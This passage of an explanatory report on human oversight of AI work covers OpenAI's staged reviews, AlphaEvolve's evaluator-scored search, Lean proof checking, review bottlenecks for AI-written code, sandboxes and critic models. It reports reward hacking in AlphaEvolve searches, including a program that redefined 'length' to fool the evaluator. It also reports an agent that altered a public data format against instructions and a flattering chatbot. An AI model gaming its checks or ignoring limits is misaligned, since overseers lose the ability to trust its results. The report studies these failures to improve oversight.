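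OpenAI has also added reviews at earlier points. On the day the cancellation became public, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would put some review before the model's weights change, a step that raters never see.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. Before staff can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real programming sessions to see how the model would behave in them. Before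 public release, the company runs further tests, has outsiders examine its most capable models, and reviews any warnings that monitoring produced during staff use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.

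Weeks of use by staff should reveal more than a few conversations with expert testers, and outside assessors have less reason to care about daily user numbers. But OpenAI staff who use a model to write code may never discuss their personal lives with it the way ChatGPT's users do. The company admitted in 2025 that it hadn't paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Flattering answers to those requests can do the most harm and still earn a thumbs-up.

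## AlphaEvolve, where a program scores proposals before people see them

The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had no numbers to support them. Proposals are much easier to judge when a program can measure how good they are, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works only on problems where this is possible. Language models propose thousands of edits to a computer program. An automatic evaluator scores each proposal by running or checking it, and filters out most of them before an engineer looks at any.

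### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that starts and ends with people:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator. The starting program can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other earlier programs and their scores.
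3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, where high-scoring programs become the parents of later ones. The database also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.
6. People examine the best results and decide what to use.

The evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the "fitness function", plays the part of natural selection. Unlike RLHF, the search leaves the models' weights unchanged. It improves the collection of earlier programs in the prompts. When the researchers gave the models the original program every time instead, the results were clearly worse on both problems tested.

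Scoring one program can take 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange tests in order of difficulty and drop weak candidates early. Some problems also need an exact evaluator. In a search for ways to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible, the evaluator rounded each candidate's entries to the nearest whole or half number so that an approximate method could not pass as an exact one. The search found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

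### What Google deployed, and what people checked

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of processor capacity but still has free memory can't accept more jobs, so the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a rule for ranking the machines. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory, the machine's priority is

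−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and a priority of −3. A machine with 2.5 cores and 80 GB free has c = 0.8, m = 0.1 and a priority of about −9. The job goes to the first machine because its priority is higher. On the second machine, the job would have left 72 GB of memory free but only half a core.

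The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Engineers tested the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, deployed it across Google's data centres and measured the effect again. On average it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but not sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg ranks only suitable machines. Google preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly because engineers can understand, debug and predict a short formula.

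In the second result, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used program, that multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing their size. The evaluator timed each rule on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Engineers collected matrix sizes from real use, gave half to the search and kept the other half to test the winner. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average. Changing the tile size doesn't change the underlying calculation, so the people checking the rule could concentrate on speed. Because the code contained a general rule, engineers also didn't need to retune the kernel whenever the matrix sizes changed.

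AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a TPU's arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. They could read the proposal easily because it was in Verilog, the language they normally use. The practical gain was small, since the software that turns Verilog into a chip layout independently made the same saving.

A fourth case shows most clearly what people can add after an automatic filter. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by 32%, working on compiler-generated code that engineers rarely edit by hand. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare failures, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Such a thorough check is feasible for one finished program but not for every candidate.

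### A small contribution to its own training

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose edits, so the faster matrix kernel speeds up the training of those models' successors. It cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

If a 23% speed-up to the kernel cut total training time by 1%, the kernel took up only about 4% or 5% of that time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. Ten gains of 1% each would together save just under 10%. Faster training doesn't by itself make the next model better at proposing edits, although Google could use the saved time to train it for longer.

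Saving engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising the kernel took days instead of several months. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it previously took weeks. Either way, engineers can try many more ideas, but they still choose what to optimise, write the evaluator and decide whether to deploy the result.

Google has since used the system much more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on its first year, the system is now a regular tool in TPU design. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast temporary memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database write 20% less data to storage for each request. Outside Google's own infrastructure, it improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting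 genetic variants by 30%. In July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

The first-year report lists gains but includes little about how people checked them. It quotes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. Designers can't judge a counterintuitive circuit by whether it looks right, even when it's written in a language they know well. They have to rely more on formal verification and tests, so readable code may become a weaker safeguard as proposals get stranger.

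### Reviewing the evaluator instead of the proposals

An AlphaEvolve search can run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so nobody reads them all. To study what people do instead, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The group created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over two a day per person.

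The mathematicians judged a result by how the score had changed over time, the mathematical object the program had built, and pictures of that object, but seldom by the code. They did much of their work before the long searches began, when they decided what the evaluator should reward. They rarely got this right the first time, so they usually ran short experiments and changed the setup based on the results.

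One participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions didn't show whether the search was getting closer to one. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would show this, but the participant warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of Google's team suggested allowing incomplete solutions with a large penalty for each missed edge. Choosing the size of that penalty takes mathematical judgement and affects every program the search then produces.

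Reward hacking was common. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the evaluator has to handle whatever a candidate program returns. One program returned a new type of list for which it had redefined "length". One participant often found that a search that seemed to be going well was exploiting a loophole. Google added a trial stage, in which users test their setup before an expensive search, and an AI model that checks for known loopholes. Bäuerle and colleagues found that these additions caught many problems early, but new loopholes still appeared during the searches.

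### How a search finds the missing requirement

Suppose a company wants shorter routes for delivering 60 parcels. Its evaluator adds up the distance and checks that no van is overloaded. It doesn't check that every parcel is delivered, because whoever wrote it assumed the vans would deliver them all.

| Program | Distance | Parcels delivered | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 400 km | 60 | 4 |
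| Visits the stops in a better order | 370 km | 60 | 3 |
| Also skips a remote farm | 330 km | 59 | 2 |
| Also skips two villages | 260 km | 52 | 1 |

The program that skips the farm scores well, so it becomes a parent, and one of its descendants skips the villages too. If the search ran long enough, it would produce a program that leaves every van at the depot, and anyone would notice a total distance of 0 km. But if the search stopped at 330 km, the routes would appear to be 17.5% shorter. A manager who saw only the score would probably approve the program, but might notice the missing farm if shown the routes on a map.

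The company could add a penalty of 50 km for each undelivered parcel. Skipping the farm saves 40 km, so it would no longer improve the score, but skipping a customer who adds 60 km to the route still would. Rejecting every incomplete route is safer. That works here because the starting program already delivers everything, but in the problem of the flat cuts, the same rule would have left the search without guidance.

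A large search makes such gaps more dangerous. If one proposed edit in 1,000 exploits the gap and outscores every edit that doesn't, someone who reads ten random proposals has about a 1% chance of seeing an exploit. A search through 10,000 proposals has a better than 99.99% chance of producing one, and the evaluator will rank it first. Tired human reviewers let through scattered faults, but an evaluator lets through every fault it doesn't test for, and the search then favours the faults that raise the score.

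A second check therefore helps most when it differs from the first, which wasn't the case for the students' tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Google's engineers avoided part of this problem by keeping some workloads and matrix sizes out of the search. Testing on these held-out examples can show that a program works only on the cases it was tuned for. If the same evaluator scores them, though, a missing requirement will still go undetected, so someone has to compare the winning program with what the company wanted.

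### Proof checkers in mathematics

Mathematics has a much stricter kind of automatic evaluator, the proof checker. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Programs such as Lean, the most popular among mathematicians, do this checking. A formal proof covers every case in the theorem, not just the few that tests on random inputs would sample.

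Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI made the process practical in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. A person can't review a proof that long by reading it, so Lean checks each step instead.

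On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes including repaired proofs and corrected statements. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

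About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. This alone is weak evidence for formal checking, because all three had the same error and more than half of all the manuscripts had no code. The better argument is that Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

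Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

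A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone restricts a, b and c to positive numbers but accidentally adds the condition c < a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of a statement that has almost nothing to do with Fermat's theorem. This mistake is the mathematical version of the missing delivery check, and only someone who knows what the theorem should be will notice it.

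The formal statement can also cover less than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper came with Lean code could wrongly assume that the code covers the main result.

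Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state in Lean because Lean's mathematical library already contains the necessary definitions, which experts have carefully checked. But some statements need thousands of lines of new definitions. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present a 43.1-million-line proof that every finite simple group, a basic building block of symmetry, belongs to one of several known families or is one of 26 exceptions. The work exposed a problem in a published argument, and the new proof avoids that problem. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. As of November 2026, Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions.

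The proof is some evidence that these definitions are right. If one of the groups were wrongly defined, the classification would probably leave out a real group and so be false, and Lean would reject a proof of it. This evidence is weaker for theorems that a wrong definition could make easier to prove.

Someone must also run the checker on the complete code. For the Fermat proof, Xena's writer ran out of computer memory and could check the code only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Lean has also had a bug in its kernel, the part that verifies each step, which could have let it accept an invalid proof. The kernel therefore needs review too, though this is a much smaller task than reviewing millions of lines of AI-written mathematics.

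### Work that a program cannot score

AlphaEvolve can only improve a quality that a program can score, just as a proof checker can only check a claim that someone can state formally. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but someone has to test a new drug to find out whether it works. Having agents choose and run experiments doesn't remove the need to decide what counts as success.

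Users can ask a language model to score qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity, and AlphaEvolve can use these scores in its search. The filter then depends partly on an AI system's judgment, which can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model's. Even an exact score can leave out what people most want to know. A proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, and several mathematicians using AlphaEvolve had to study a high-scoring program to find out whether it contained a new idea or had scored well by luck.

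Most changes to ordinary software are harder to score than a kernel's speed, partly because tests can't easily show whether other programmers can maintain the code two years later.

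## AI-written code at Anthropic and the limits of human code review

No single score measures the quality of ordinary software, so companies have long asked programmers to read one another's work. A programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A colleague reads it and either asks for corrections or approves it. After approval, the programmer can merge the change into the shared code.

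In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic uses Claude to help develop later versions of Claude, so a fault that reviewers miss could affect the system that proposes the next changes.

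### How Anthropic counts Claude's code

The 80% figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. Even for merged code, 80% is probably too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, which developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The figure was 25% in October 2024.

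The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that it reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's central estimate of 1.8 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the recent rise, because AI was already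 writing most of the code when output stood at 2.5 times the old level. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

The number of merged lines is also partly a count of approvals, so less careful review would raise it too.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the exact limit. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

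1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times faster. As an invented example, suppose a change takes eight hours of human work, six to write and two to review. Writing is then 75% of the total.

| Writing | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours | – |
| 45 minutes (8 times faster) | 2 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2.9 times |
| No time at all | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 times |
| 45 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 45 minutes | 4.6 times |
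| 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 8 times |

If review takes as long as before, the team can work at most four times faster, however good the AI becomes. Once writing is eight times faster, halving review time saves more time than eliminating the remaining writing time.

In the table's example, an eightfold rise in output leaves an engineer with the same working hours one hour for each change instead of eight. Even if writing the code took no time, that hour would be half the time review alone used to take. Real engineers divide their time differently, and those who originally spent less than an eighth of it on review could in principle still review as carefully. But Kwa makes a similar argument about all the work that surrounds coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every line still needed as much other work as before, their output of code could at most have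 doubled. An eightfold rise suggests that people now spend less time on each line.

Spending less human review time per line may be harmless, since Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge, and some code needs little study. But overloaded reviewers who skim would also spend less time per line, and figures for merged code can't distinguish skimming from a harmless reduction.

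When different people write and review code, a queue forms if programmers submit more than reviewers can handle. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a week and its programmers used to submit 40. With AI they submit 100. After four weeks, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one has four weeks of reviews ahead of it. The team can submit less, find more reviewers or review faster. Reviewing faster is the easiest option because it has no immediate downside, but false approvals can then grow much faster than the number of pull requests.

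The amount of code is also growing rapidly outside the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. Anthropic reports that GitHub was recording 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### From more code to faster research

Kwa uses a standard economic formula to estimate how eight times as much code affects research output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps them with nothing else, their total output grows with the square root of their code output, or about 2.8 times. Wordy or barely useful code would lower that figure, and Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa cites an estimate that a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would make research as a whole about 1.8 times faster.

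People's own estimates tend to be higher. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median estimate was that AI made people three times as fast, but they estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They may have been thinking of METR's experiment from the year before, in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

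METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provided an outside estimate. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data on models, staff and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

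METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic had named human review as one in June. Both could be right, because slow review of production code needn't hold up experiments, and a company can relieve the pressure by using automated reviewers or reviewing less. A shortage of chips can hold up a company for years, but managers can quickly clear a review backlog by lowering the standard for approval. Amdahl's law assumes that the slow step stays in place, so it gives less protection against runaway acceleration than it seems to.

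Google's case shows that a large share of AI-written code doesn't by itself imply faster research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that some components of AI research and development were becoming automated, but people remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is much looser than full automation.

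### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Tests can reduce the amount of code people need to read, because a company can run thousands of them on every change. To find out how much tests miss, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. They came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI models real problems from open-source software and tests their solutions automatically. METR showed them 296 AI-written solutions, 265 of which had passed the tests, without revealing who had written them.

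The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed. Some failed to solve the reported problem, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

The maintainers also judged 47 human-written solutions that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. The "roughly half" includes this adjustment.

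That 68% means maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once approved. They rated the average human-written solution as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches, on which reviewers differ. Part of the disagreement may come from the experiment, since the maintainers were judging old problems without their usual automated tools. Even so, human approval is an inconsistent standard, and reviewers sometimes reject changes that aren't faulty.

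The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems and doesn't present the result as a limit on what AI can do. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of solutions that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many more of the failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Better models may leave reviewers with fewer obvious errors and a larger proportion of faults that only someone reading the code would notice.

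Anthropic's evidence is more recent and more favourable. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Many of the company's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. However, the success rate could include faulty work that users mistakenly approved. Another Claude model classifies a session as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction, and users don't correct faults they overlook.

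Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a different solution that works just as well may fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. For 27 problems, maintainers looked at solutions that had failed the tests, and they found a valid solution for only one of the problems.

### A pull request written overnight

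Google's *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one AI-written pull request. Weale, Yang and Biernat asked the company's new model to speed up a toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files.

On the first attempt, the agent worked for two hours and found real improvements. But it subtly altered a data format that outside programs rely on, despite instructions to leave the public interface unchanged. It ran only 216 of the toolkit's nearly 17,000 tests, and its pull request left out the measurements reviewers would need to judge the speedup.

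Before the second attempt, the engineers put the maintainers' written guidelines where the agent could read them, as they would for a new colleague. They also asked for one pull request that the maintainers would approve, with before-and-after measurements. The agent worked overnight for 11 hours. Three minutes before it finished, it found a bug in its own changes, and it reran all 16,892 tests before stopping.

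The result contained six proposed improvements across 32 files, and the engineers accepted two. Those two cut the time the toolkit spends preparing long sessions by about 40% and made it load 21% faster. An optimisation can work and still not justify the extra code, so the four rejected changes were not necessarily broken. An automatic rule that merged whatever passed the tests could easily have let in all six.

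Written guidelines made the review easier because the agent dealt with many likely objections before anyone had to raise them. But guidelines can contain only what the maintainers thought to write down, and these didn't prevent the four rejections. Asking for a single pull request may have made the review harder, since reviewers had to separate six ideas that touched 32 files. With six smaller requests, they could have approved the good ideas individually.

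This is a single project that Google chose for a model launch, and agents do much better at some kinds of work than at others. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of its own agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A reviewer who has learned to trust an agent on one kind of task could easily trust it too much on another.

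### Requests for permission

Coding agents also need review while they work. Many ask the user for permission before running a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere. These requests can lead to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues expect.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 would do harm. Someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time and will let through one harmful command every ten working days, on average. Reading each request for 20 seconds would take 33 minutes a day and would almost never change the decision, so people learn that reading is pointless.

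Asking users for permission less often might help more than telling them to concentrate. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands can't reach live data or the internet, and require permission only for actions that go outside it. If this cuts the requests to two a day, and those still include all the harmful ones, one request in 20 is now harmful, and reading both carefully takes less than a minute. This works only if the sandbox keeps the agent isolated and the rules correctly identify which actions need permission, so someone has to review the sandbox and the rules too.

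Google's overnight run went further, since the agent worked unattended. The engineers made their decision the next day, when they could examine the finished changes, test results and measurements. They had instructed the agent not to merge the pull request. A setting that blocks merging without a person's approval is safer, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

### Whether people should still read every line

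Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and spend their time on review once Claude writes code as well as they do. But if people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, the company will have to decide how much of the code people should read.

One reason to read every line is that tests miss some faults. METR's maintainers found many of these, and Google's engineers turned down four proposals after the agent had run every test available. Reading also keeps people familiar with the system they are responsible for. One Anthropic employee had good days when everything worked, but also days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Someone who has approved thousands of lines without understanding them will struggle to repair them in an emergency.

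The alternative is to judge code by what it does. Developers can run tests and use a staged rollout, in which they release a change to a small share of users, watch for problems, and restore the old version if anything goes wrong. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. For work like this, the fall in errors is better evidence than the opinion of a reviewer tired from reading hundreds of fixes, as long as someone checks that the fixes removed the errors and didn't just stop the system from reporting them.

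A staged rollout catches some faults better than others. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in 1,000 normally fails, and its developers try a change on 1% of the traffic. They expect about 10 failures in those 10,000 requests. If the change breaks one request in 20, they will see about 500 more and can withdraw it before most users notice. If it breaks one in 10,000, they will see about 11 failures, too few to distinguish from chance, but the same fault would cause 100 extra failures a day after a full release. If the change lets one customer read another's files, no request fails, so monitoring for failures would not reveal the problem even after a full release.

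Relying on tests and monitoring therefore makes sense for faults that are visible, frequent and easy to reverse. The case for it is weaker for security, stored data and the formats that other companies' programs depend on, where damage may be permanent or appear somewhere the developer isn't looking. The altered data format in Google's first attempt was a fault of this kind. Line-by-line review is easier to justify for these changes, but requiring it everywhere would use up the attention they need.

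Closely reviewing only high-stakes code would still be a lot of work. Kwa considers a version of the economic model in which AI speeds up low-stakes coding much more than high-stakes coding. If researchers originally divided their coding time equally between the two, Kwa's assumptions imply that low-stakes code has grown about twelvefold and high-stakes code about fourfold. Reviewers who read only the high-stakes code closely would therefore have about four times as much to read as before, compared with eight times as much if they read everything.

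Letting low-stakes changes skip full review also depends on sorting the changes correctly. Reviewers can check the sorting by carefully reading a random sample of the changes that skipped full review. If 2,000 such changes went through in a month and a sample of 100 contains no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 3%. The 2,000 changes could still include up to 60 serious faults, so the sample can show that the sorting hasn't failed badly, but not that it is safe.

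AI companies have particular reason to treat the code that trains and tests their models as high-stakes. As the AI Security Institute points out, the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next, and faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. A fault in a safety test may also go unnoticed because it produces a reassuring score, which the company would then use to decide whether to release the model.

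## AI systems that help reviewers or take their place

An AI reviewer can point out possible faults to a person, who then decides, or it can make the decision itself. Both uses are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't judge reliably without help. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues argued in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), RLHF depends on raters' ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and that ability doesn't grow as the models improve.

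### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT commented that an attacker could get past the check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2".

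A rater who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has found it, so the researchers planted bugs:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor rates several critiques of the edited code, noting whether each one catches the planted bug and whether it complains about problems that don't exist.
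4. A reward model learns from these ratings, and the researchers use it to train CriticGPT, as in ordinary RLHF.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, over human critiques according to the paper but over ChatGPT's according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). The human critics came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Their critiques were preferred less often mainly because they contained fewer comments, and sometimes because the critics didn't know the software library.

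CriticGPT also invented bugs. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but it also contains more false complaints. The researchers built a setting to control this tradeoff, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They described the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as still quite high even with this setting.

In a test of people and CriticGPT working together, contractors were given critiques that CriticGPT had already written and could edit them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone. They were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. So CriticGPT found most of the faults, and people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

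CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data that human raters had approved. The researchers ran it on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", and people rechecked those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who worked without critiques did so 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from raters believing false criticisms, which OpenAI says sometimes happened.

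McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, because testing this would have meant repeating all of RLHF with and without the critic. They note that the assumption could fail if the critic introduces a consistent bias, which may do more harm in training than the scattered human mistakes it removes.

### Automated reviewers in 2026

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, but by 2026 Anthropic was running a team of AI agents on nearly every pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. One comment stopped a change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem. At an outside company, the AI agents found an older bug that was silently wiping stored encryption keys.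 It was in code next to the proposed change, where a person checking only the change would have had little reason to look.

Anthropic also tested an automated reviewer retrospectively and estimated that having it review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. All of those bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, so these catches would have been in addition to what the existing checks stopped. For example, if people stop 80 of every 100 bugs and the AI catches a third of the other 20, about 13 get through instead of 20.

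Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and the estimate assumes that engineers would have acted on the warnings. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the result doesn't show how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of what it reviews.

Science has a similar shortage of reviewers. Submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to an estimated 74,000 in 2026 (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, 2026). In October 2026 Google publicly released Deep Review, a successor to the Paper Assistant Tool. It takes 10 to 20 minutes to check a paper for mathematical errors, gaps in logic and unsupported claims (Buntz, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*, 2026).

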